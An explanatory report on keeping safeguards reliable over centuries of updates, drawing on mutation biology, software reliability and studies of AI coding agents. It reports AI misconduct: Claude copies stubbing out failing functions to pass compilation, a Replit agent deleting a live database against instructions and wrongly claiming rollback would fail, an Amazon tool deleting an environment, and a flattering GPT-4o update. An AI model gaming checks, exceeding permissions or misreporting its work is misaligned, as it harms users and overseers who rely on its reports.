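The threshold depends on strong assumptions. The formula ignores mutations that restore the original, as *Huge progeny production during the transient of a quasi-species model* (2010) notes. The standard example also assumes one best sequence, with all others equally inferior. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows that if the effects of mutations simply add up, the population deteriorates gradually and there is no sharp threshold. In small populations, the threshold can be far from Eigen's value, according to *Stochastic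 Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025).

Applying the formula to every base in a large genome would be misleading. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of inherited mutation in animals at roughly one in a billion to one in 100 million per base per generation. At the upper end, a child would have about 64 new mutations, so practically nobody inherits a perfect copy. People survive because most of those mutations don't matter. If only one base in 100 mattered, the child would have an average of 0.64 mutations that mattered.

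### The drift barrier

The biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains why evolution might stop improving the accuracy of DNA repair before almost all mutations are eliminated, even though harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones. Each improvement leaves fewer mutations for the next one to prevent. Eventually the benefit of another improvement is so small that genetic drift, meaning chance differences in who survives and reproduces, outweighs it.

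As a rule of thumb, selection can act reliably on a difference in reproductive success only if the difference is larger than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. Suppose a gene variant makes DNA copying slightly less accurate and reduces reproductive success by one part in 10,000. The variant can spread by luck in a population of 1,000, where the limit is one in 2,000, but selection will tend to remove it in a population of a million, where the limit is one in two million.

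Larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. Single-celled organisms with huge populations do have mutation rates per generation 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates, but de Manuel and colleagues say it is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. Species with small populations also tend to live longer. A variant that adds mutations every year does more damage before reproduction in long-lived species, so selection against it is stronger.

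Another objection is that greater accuracy has drawbacks. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* points out that proofreading and repair take time and energy, and that mutations are occasionally beneficial. Evolution may therefore stop improving accuracy when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, even in a very large population. Changes that reduce mutation can also have side effects. In *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential*, bacteria with one such change could not reach as high a population density.

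In another experiment, bacteria without mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* takes this as a sign that the remaining layers of protection had spare capacity. Selection acts on the total error rate, so when one layer improves, the others can deteriorate. Similarly, mechanics in a workshop could become less careful because they trust the inspector.

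Operators face a version of the drift barrier when they try to learn from failures alone. With few safeguards and rare accidents, they can't tell a slightly better procedure from a lucky one. But unlike natural selection, engineers can work out why a procedure fails and correct it without waiting for more accidents.

### Where the analogy fails

DNA has lasted partly because organisms make many copies and selection removes bad ones. If each copy has a 10% chance of a fatal error and every survivor divides into two, the population still grows by 80% per generation. But when a city depends on a single dam, the survival of dams elsewhere doesn't protect it. If each update to such a safeguard has a 10% chance of causing a fatal error, the safeguard has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 updates.

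A large fleet of identical devices is closer to a biological population, and a staged rollout resembles selection, because engineers reject an update that fails on the first few devices. But mutations usually differ from one cell to another, whereas a software update can put the same fault in every device. This kind of selection may also miss faults in standby safeguards. Fish populations that live in dark caves for many generations often lose their sight, because selection doesn't preserve eyes they never use. A fleet of safeguards could lose a function in the same way if nobody tested it between emergencies.

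Natural selection also preserves whatever reproduces, even if it no longer serves its original purpose, and this happens among cells inside the body too. According to *Metabolite-induced DNA damage drives stochastic stem cell loss and clonal hematopoiesis*, chemotherapy favours blood stem cells with mutations in genes that control the response to DNA damage. Those cells can multiply at the expense of healthy ones, although the mutations raise the patient's risk of disease. Similarly, a self-updating safeguard that kept whichever versions ran longest without shutting down might come to favour versions that ignored real alarms.

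Unlike cells, engineers can store an exact copy of the original program and check the working version against it. A cell has no separate master copy, so it can't recognise a mutation that has reached both strands. A safeguard can use a stored original to undo accidental changes, but comparing the two versions can't show whether a deliberate update was a good idea.

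## How errors add up over thousands of updates

A safeguard that has to work for centuries will probably need many deliberate updates. Most bad updates do limited harm because somebody notices the fault and reverses it. But a system can't detect or undo some errors, such as the one that silenced the Viking 1 lander. Over thousands of updates, even a very small chance of such an error in each one can make losing the safeguard almost certain.

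### A constant risk per update

If every update has the same probability p of causing an unrecoverable error, and the errors are independent, the chance of surviving N updates is

(1 − p)ᴺ

A safeguard updated monthly for 1,000 years goes through 12,000 updates. If each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable error, the safeguard has about a 30% chance of lasting that long.

| Chance of an unrecoverable error per monthly update | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
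|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.0006% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.8% | 89% | 30% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 98.8% | 89% |

For a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the chance p that an update causes an unrecoverable failure has to be below about one in 1.2 million. Yin and colleagues' low estimate was that roughly one in seven operating-system fixes was wrong. If updates went wrong at that rate, no more than about one wrong update in 170,000 could be unrecoverable.

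Updating once a year instead of once a month would raise the 30% to 90%, but only if the larger yearly updates were no riskier than the monthly ones.

### Lasting indefinitely

With a constant p, the chance of survival always falls towards zero eventually. A safeguard can have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its updates keep getting safer. If pₙ is the probability of an unrecoverable error in the nth update, the chance of surviving all of them is

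(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the errors are independent and each probability is below 1, the chance of surviving every update, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, is above zero only when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite total. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of survival is never more than e raised to minus the total, so it falls to zero if the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, later updates add so little risk that the chance levels off above zero.

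A safeguard that is updated indefinitely can stay reliable only if the error probability falls fast enough from one update to the next. If the nth update has an error probability of 1% divided by n, the sum of these probabilities grows without limit. If it is 1% divided by n², the sum levels off at about 1.6%, and the safeguard has a 98.4% chance of never failing. But this requires the error probability to fall to about one in 14 billion by the 12,000th update.

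Over any period that people could plan for, the size of the summed failure chances matters more than whether the sum would stay finite if updates continued forever. If the nth update has a 1%/n chance of making the safeguard fail, the sum grows without limit, but the safeguard has a 90% chance of surviving 12,000 updates and an 81% chance of surviving a billion, which would take more than 80 million years.

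Real programs seem to improve much more slowly than either formula requires. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, programmers raised the expected time to the next failure by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. If the failure rate kept falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of total testing time, the expected number of failures would grow without limit. Few of those failures would be unrecoverable, but there is no obvious reason for the unrecoverable ones to become rarer much faster than the rest.

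*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the finite-total condition to AI systems that modify themselves. In these systems, a program called a gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. The preprint calls a system that meets the condition "almost surely safe", meaning safe with probability 1, but a finite total guarantees only some chance of never failing. For example, if a million unsafe proposals each have a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, the total is 1, and the gate has only a 37% chance of rejecting them all.

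A very strict gate also rejects most good changes if they look much like bad ones. In an example with that same total risk, Scrivens calculates that a gate would accept at most about 87 good changes in a million. This assumes that the average good and bad changes are one standard deviation apart on whatever the gate measures. If they were three standard deviations apart, the same formula would give about 40,000, so improving the measurement could help far more than tightening the threshold.

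### Checks with a shared blind spot

Operators can tolerate more mistakes if they catch nearly all of them before installation. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains an error that would be unrecoverable, and three independent checks each miss 5% of such errors. Together, the checks miss one error in 8,000, so the chance of installing at least one over 12,000 updates is about 0.15%.

If all three checks share a blind spot that covers 1% of errors, the total risk is about 11%. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely reduce that risk. To bring it down to 1%, the operators would have to shrink the blind spot to less than about one error in 1,200.

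Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

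One explanation Littlewood and Strigini give is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Some errors in updates could likewise be hard for every reviewer to catch. Suppose three reviewers work without influencing each other, and each misses 62% of the hardest twentieth of errors and 2% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 5% overall, but all three miss the same error 1.2% of the time, about a hundred times as often as if their misses were independent. The total risk over 12,000 updates is then 13%.

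Operators are unlikely to discover a small shared blind spot by testing. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program would fail together once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failures, so the testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

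### Errors in the updater, the checker and the standard

These calculations treat the checks as fixed, but over 1,000 years the operators will have to update them too. An error can then be in the safeguard, the updater that installs changes, the checker that tests those changes, or the standard it tests them against.

| Location of the error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | A flood barrier closes too slowly | Test it against the standard |
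| Updater | Settings go to the wrong memory address, as on Mars Global Surveyor | Read the memory back after each change |
| Checker | The checking tool passes a file that crashes computers, as at CrowdStrike | Give it updates with known faults |
| Standard | The specified flood height is out of date | Measure the river or sea again |

An error in the checker can be worse than one in the safeguard because it affects every later update. In the example with three independent checks, if one fails unnoticed, an error becomes 20 times as likely to get through. If a bad update disabled all three after 500 years, the safeguard would have about a 0.25% chance of surviving the remaining 6,000 updates.

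More testing doesn't remove this problem. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have made it feasible to simulate very extensive testing, but that confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", which judges each result right or wrong, can be trusted.

A mistaken standard is even harder to detect from inside the system. If the specified flood height is too low, a reliable checker will approve barriers that are too low and may reject a correct design as faulty. To find the error, someone has to compare the specified height with the river's actual flood levels.

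Operators can limit these errors by never changing the updater, the checker and the standard in the same release. They can then test the new updater with the old checker, and keep the old checker running beside its replacement until their results have matched for a long time. This makes it less likely that a single mistake disables both a safeguard and the check that would reveal the failure, though it doesn't help with errors that both checkers miss.

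### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Copying errors are the easiest kind to control. In January 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the California Institute of Technology on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes give wrong answers. In the published notes, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he treats error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an outside accident.

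The simplest method is to have three parts do the same job and take the majority answer. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can fail too, so the machine can't be more reliable than its last vote-counter. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. At intervals, "restoring organs" bring wires that disagree back towards the majority, so no single part decides the result. The method works only if the parts are reliable enough, much as Eigen's threshold limits how inaccurately a population can copy its genes.

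The same principle can protect stored data. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping each year. Every year, a program compares 21 copies and rewrites them all to match the majority. A file of a billion bits then has about a 3% chance of losing even one bit in a million years. With 31 copies, the chance is about one in 400 million.

Gács (1986) notes that information stored during a computation decays and needs active maintenance. Without the yearly rewriting, each copy of a bit would have a 43% chance of being wrong after a century, and the majority of 21 copies would have more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

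The rewriting is therefore necessary, but it can also destroy the file. If the program has a one-in-a-million chance each year of overwriting every copy with nonsense, the file has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, whether there are 21 copies or 31. Extra copies don't reduce this risk, so the operators need a safer program or a separate archive that the program can't write to.

### Whether error correction could preserve goals

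Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply error correction to something more ambitious in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The argument can be broken into five steps:

1. People could store detailed goals as digital data, perhaps by storing whole AI systems that have those goals.
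2. Error correction could keep the data exact.
3. Copies in many places could survive local disasters.
4. AI systems could carry out the goals, while others compared them with the stored originals and replaced any that had drifted.
5. The institution would therefore keep its goals unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings stopped it.

The arithmetic of redundant copies strongly supports steps 2 and 3, provided the copies don't all depend on one faulty program. Step 1 is less straightforward because any goals in today's neural networks are mixed up with everything else the network has learned. People would have to preserve the whole network rather than a separate file of goals, and further training could change its goals along with its skills.

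Step 4 is harder to justify because it depends on judgement as well as copying. Digital systems do avoid some of the ways human institutions drift, such as staff retiring and being replaced by people with different values, which supports *AGI and Lock-in*. But somebody still has to decide what counts as drift. A participant in an online exchange, *The Control Problem*, makes a similar objection to the idea that error-correcting codes could keep an AI system's goals intact almost indefinitely. The participant argues that such codes don't protect a system across different levels of abstraction, so accurate data does not guarantee accurate behaviour.

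Error-correcting codes work because only certain patterns of bits are valid. A few flipped bits usually produce an invalid pattern, and the nearest valid one is almost certainly the original. Decisions can't be corrected this way because there is no list of valid ones. For example, an instruction to open a dam's gates can be well formed and still flood a town.

Error correction can eliminate only part of the risk of each update, because it prevents copying errors but not bad decisions. If each update has a one in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable error, and half of these errors come from copying, perfect copying raises the chance of surviving 12,000 updates from 30% to 55%. Perfect copying helps much more in a system that seldom needs new decisions.

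### An exact copy in a changed world

A flood barrier might be programmed to close when the sea reaches three metres above a mark on the harbour wall. Perfect error correction could preserve that rule for 1,000 years, but if the land behind the barrier sank by a metre, the gates would close too late. The software reused on the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way.

Leaving instructions alone can be riskier than updating them. Suppose a rule is never updated, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that changes in the world make it fatally wrong. The rule then has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If yearly updates kept it suited to the world, and each update had a 0.01% chance of causing an unrecoverable error, that chance would rise to 90%.

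Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's approach could handle this better than a fixed rule. An institution could keep its goals while changing its methods, and could ask a stored copy of the original AI system how the goals apply to a new situation. A goal such as "protect the town from floods" would also outlast a rule about three metres. But a broader goal leaves more for the system to interpret. Identical stored copies given the same question will tend to make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them adds little.

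No one can test those interpretations on situations that haven't arisen, either. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Even if the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* succeeds, it shows only that goals can last, and the same methods would preserve a mistaken standard just as well as a good one.

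### What a clean record can prove

The 3/n limit for accident-free tests also applies to updates. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an error per update (p) is below 0.00000084, operators need about 3.6 million error-free updates under unchanged conditions. At one update a month, that takes 300,000 years. If one error occurs along the way, they need about 5.7 million updates in total.

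Using many safeguards at once shortens the wait for evidence about the risk of updating, but only if their updates are separate trials. A thousand safeguards with different updates could supply that evidence in 300 years. If all 1,000 receive the same update, they may all fail for the same reason, so the operators learn little more than they would from updating one safeguard.

Engineers face the same difficulty with aircraft. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer whose chance of failing in ten hours must be no more than one in a billion. A single computer that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 computers tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

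One estimate extrapolates from the rate at which programmers found bugs in six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

For a system that acts rarely, simulation is much faster than testing in real time. If a computer can simulate an update in a tenth of a second, it can simulate 3.6 million updates in about four days. The simulation is useful only if its updates resemble the real ones of the next 1,000 years and the program that checks the results is correct.

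Real updates also change the system that the record describes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program, so a long clean record before the fix is weak evidence about what comes after it. Operators can instead treat the record as evidence about their way of making updates. If all n updates so far have succeeded and the operators have no other information, a standard formula gives the chance that the next will succeed as

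(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After a century of successful monthly updates, the chance that the next one fails is about one in 1,200. By the same reasoning, the chance that all 12,000 updates over the next 1,000 years succeed is 9%. Even after 1,000 years without an error, the chance of another 1,000 years without one is about 50%.

Operators usually have other information, such as how simple the design is. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, because a few lines of code are easier to check than an air traffic control system. They also suggest estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it has no faults that could cause a failure.

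An update method that can never cause an unrecoverable error stays safe however often it is used, which could matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose engineers are 99% sure they have such a method, and that otherwise each update has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable error. The average risk is then one in 100,000 per update. If every update carried that risk independently, the chance of surviving 12,000 updates would be 89%. In this case, the chance is at least 99% for any number of updates. But the 99% is hard to justify, especially when the system and its surroundings keep changing.

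Mathematical proof is the most obvious way to show that an update is safe. A gate that accepts only changes proven safe avoids the trade-off Scrivens describes between rejecting bad changes and accepting good ones. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, for changes of the size tested, the guarantee relied on estimates of the model's sensitivity.

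*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when programs can run without limits, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. With time limits and a finite list of proposals, a gate can check every case, but only against whatever score it measures. A safeguard can often do without some improvements, so it may be reasonable to reject changes that nobody can prove safe. However, a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. If that description is wrong, the gate can approve a fatal update even when the proof is correct. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

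One response is to avoid relying on any single program for such low error rates. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s said analysts should never assume safety software had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on demand. Plants that needed better protection had to add separate safeguards.

### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a lastingly low risk of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. This risk adds up over centuries in the same way that the risk of error adds up over updates. A constant risk of 1% per century gives humanity a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 years and practically no chance of avoiding it for 100,000. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never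 suffering a catastrophe is about 90%.

Adjusting maintenance schedules can't keep lowering the risk forever, because each safeguard has a minimum risk that no schedule can reduce. In the earlier example of test intervals, the minimum is 171 accidents per million years, which makes an accident more likely than not within about 4,000 years. To keep lowering the risk, people would have to keep improving the safeguards themselves, and each improvement is another update that could go wrong.

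A catastrophe may still never happen after the safeguard against it is lost. Suppose a disaster that would end civilisation happens once in 10,000 years on average, and a safeguard prevents it for as long as the safeguard works. Without the safeguard, the risk over 1,000 years is 9.5%. If the safeguard is updated monthly and each update has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying it for good, it has only a 30% chance of lasting the full period, but it still cuts the risk to about 4%.

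If people outside the system can rebuild the safeguard within ten years of losing it, the risk falls to about 0.12%, because an error that the safeguard can't undo by itself causes a gap in protection instead of a permanent loss. If they take a century to notice the loss and rebuild, the risk is about 1%, so it is very important to test an idle safeguard regularly. In this example, being able to rebuild within ten years reduces the risk more than making each update ten times safer, which would reduce it only to about 0.6%.

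Rebuilding a safeguard doesn't help if its failure causes an irreversible disaster. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could in principle steer one towards Earth. For such a safeguard, operators still need to keep the risk of a disastrous failure to one in 1.2 million per update to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 years of monthly updates. The safest course may be a design that can't cause the disaster, even if it protects slightly less well.

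## Whether AI-run safeguards could repair and update themselves safely

An AI system could test a safeguard every night and repair it within minutes, but it could also break the safeguard, or thousands of copies of it at once. The harm it could do depends partly on how much people let it change.

### Three degrees of self-updating

| Degree | What the AI does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
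| AI-proposed updates | Writes each change | Whether to accept each change |
| Bounded self-updating | Changes the safeguard without asking | The limits, the tests and the updater |
| Full self-updating | Also changes the updater and the tests | Little beyond the original instructions |

AI models now routinely propose software updates. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a tool that constantly feeds Bun strange inputs. When an input exposes a bug, Anthropic's AI model Claude writes a fix and people review it.

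Some systems also update themselves within limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a 28-month study of a software company. Towards the end of the study, the company began to let some changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval.

Only parts of full self-updating seem to exist. During a large rewrite of Bun, Sumner had Claude edit the instructions that controlled its own work, but he asked for the edits and monitored the results. No published account appears to describe a safeguard whose AI maintainer can freely change its own tests and updater.

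If reviewers approve every update an AI proposes, the safeguard becomes self-updating in practice, without anyone having decided that it should. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without comment, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

### The hopeful argument

The case for trusting AI with this work has three premises:

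1. AI makes fewer harmful mistakes per change than people do.
2. It catches most of the mistakes it does make.
3. It doesn't put off maintenance.

If all three premises are true, an AI-run safeguard would have few latent faults and seldom suffer from a bad update. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about lasting goals depends on similar premises, because it relies on AI systems to correct one another. If the first premise is weak, good checks could compensate, provided they don't share a blind spot.

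### Errors per change

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to edit files and run programs. Developers usually test coding agents on single tasks, but maintenance means making one change after another to the same program. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten current agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 real projects. The agent started each request with the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agent wasn't told the results.

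The agents completed about 95% of requests when they worked on the human developers' code. In the chains, the final program passed every test only 51% of the time. A 5% failure rate per request is enough to explain much of this drop. If each of 20 requests has an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 succeed 36% of the time. The agents completed about 40% of chains without a mistake at any step. In the other successful chains, they made a mistake and later fixed it.

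A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, so it is a maintenance-induced failure. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes every request in a chain carries the same independent risk.

| Model | Chains completed | Chains with a regression | Implied regression risk per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 22.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
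| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 35.1% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 42.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 2.7% |

Unnoticed mistakes did the most damage. Agent-written code that passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base for further work as the developers' code. But the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it started from broken code than from the developers' code. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of requests that followed no failures and 61% of those that followed three or more. The agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the test failures.

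Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but after each failed request they told the model only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. However, the share with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model, because some repairs broke something else.

Older models did worse on a similar test. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 100 maintenance tasks, each covering an average of 71 successive changes in a real project's history. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, got through more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so the error rate per change is probably falling.

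Neither study shows whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Both treated the developers' finished code as the correct answer and did not count the mistakes developers made before reaching it. Yin and colleagues' error rates for human fixes aren't comparable because they come from harder programs and different kinds of change. According to *TDAD* (2026), most coding benchmarks focus on how many tasks an agent solves and report regressions only incidentally, if at all.

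There is less evidence about repairs to services that are already running. In early 2025, agents resolved 13.8% of the simulated service failures in IBM's ITBench benchmark. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is weak evidence of what they can do now.

### The Bun rewrite

The Bun rewrite is probably the most impressive example of AI maintenance so far. Bun had frequent crashes and memory leaks, partly because its programming language, Zig, requires programmers to release memory by hand. Another language, Rust, catches many memory mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate about 535,000 lines of code into Rust. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

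One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning. The final program also had to pass all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. These tests were in a third language, so the team could use them on the new version without rewriting them. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

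By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, while the new version had fixed 128 bugs from the old one. On those numbers, the intervention did far more good than harm, but the two counts aren't quite comparable because the 19 include only regressions noticed within eight weeks, and the 128 include bugs fixed by later improvements as well as by the translation itself. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Willison (2026), a software developer, independently confirmed that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code.

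One regression got past so many checks because Claude had put a necessary step inside a command that Rust runs in test versions of a program but removes from the version users receive. The test version therefore worked, but the released version didn't. Much the same thing happened with the Finnish valves, which passed their tests when cold but leaked when hot.

The project also needed a person to notice when the work was going wrong. Early on, copies of Claude undid one another's changes. Later, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He changed the instructions both times. An AI maintainer working alone would have to recognise such shortcuts itself. A test that checked only whether the code compiled would not have caught them.

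### Whether AI can check its own work

Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study wrote and ran their own tests before submitting work, but passing these tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. The researchers also asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code with known bugs and found a more favourable result. The best reviewer included the bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model a few months earlier. Both results can be true, because a reviewer that lists five possible faults in every change can find many real bugs and still be unable to tell good code from bad. The same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a company's internal code than on public projects, and a safeguard's code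 is more likely to resemble internal code.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance if each question had three wrong answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap among AI systems that grade written work, including the more capable models from different companies.

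The chains of coding requests show the same pattern. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on about 45 of the 280 chains (16%). If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail on fewer than one chain. Some requests are probably hard for any programmer, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested for human-written software, so this doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw. But agreement among the ten agents is still much weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently.

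Using a different company's model as the second reviewer can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small, some of its records are of uncertain origin, and the reviewers were older models.

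Human reviewers seem to overlap less than AI reviewers in the faults they find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so they could add to a human panel without replacing it. Reviewing papers is very different from checking a safeguard, but a mix of people and AI would probably find more faults than the same number of AI reviewers alone.

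A reviewer that can edit the work can also introduce new faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex revised their own and each other's programs, describes cases where the reviewer broke correct code by tidying a delicate detail. Reporting a fault is safer than fixing it, unless a separate test then checks the result.

### Cheap upkeep and more changes

The third premise, that AI won't put off maintenance, looks plausible because AI makes many jobs cheaper. But cheaper maintenance also leads to more changes, and each one can go wrong. A study by He and colleagues examined a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", which others can review before it goes into the main program. By April 2026, the average developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests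 as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues measured reversals directly and estimate that, by April 2026, a typical developer's use of AI had led to 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reversals, so each change was about 22% less likely to be a reversal. The company also had more developers, and its total number of changes tripled, so total reversals probably more than doubled.

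This is reassuring for a company that can easily reverse a bad change. It is less reassuring for a standby safeguard, where a faulty change may go unnoticed and so never be reversed. The reversal rate could also have stayed low because reviewers were finding fewer problems. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on service failures or long-term upkeep.

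Routine upkeep, such as updating tests and shared components, grew 1.9 times, about the same as changes overall, so the company didn't spend its extra capacity mainly on neglected maintenance either. New features grew 2.1 times, and each one gives the company more to maintain. AI also helped least with old code, which will make up most of any safeguard meant to last for centuries. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

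Constant testing would be unwise even if labour were free. The earlier formula for the best interval between tests already left out labour costs. In the example given with it, daily testing would lead to more than 20 times as many accidents as testing every 52 days. Daily testing would be best only if each test were about 2,700 times less likely to cause an accident. AI could help by designing a gentler test, such as one that reads a sensor without starting the machine.

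### Outages linked to AI tools

In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

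The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service was interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make a change. The tool had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any other tool could have caused the same problem.

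Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. Under the counterfactual test, the outage required both the tool's decision to delete the environment and permissions that allowed the deletion. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage in either case, even if the tool's decisions were no better. These two incidents can't show how often AI tools cause outages, because nobody has published how many similar changes succeeded. The DORA surveys found only a correlation between AI adoption and less stable releases.

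### Updates that weaken an AI system

If an AI runs a safeguard, people have to maintain the AI too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The updated model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

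A staged rollout couldn't catch the update's flattery because it measured whether users were pleased, and people like being flattered. Rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old version and people outside the system had noticed the problem. An AI maintainer that judged the update by the same ratings would probably have kept it.

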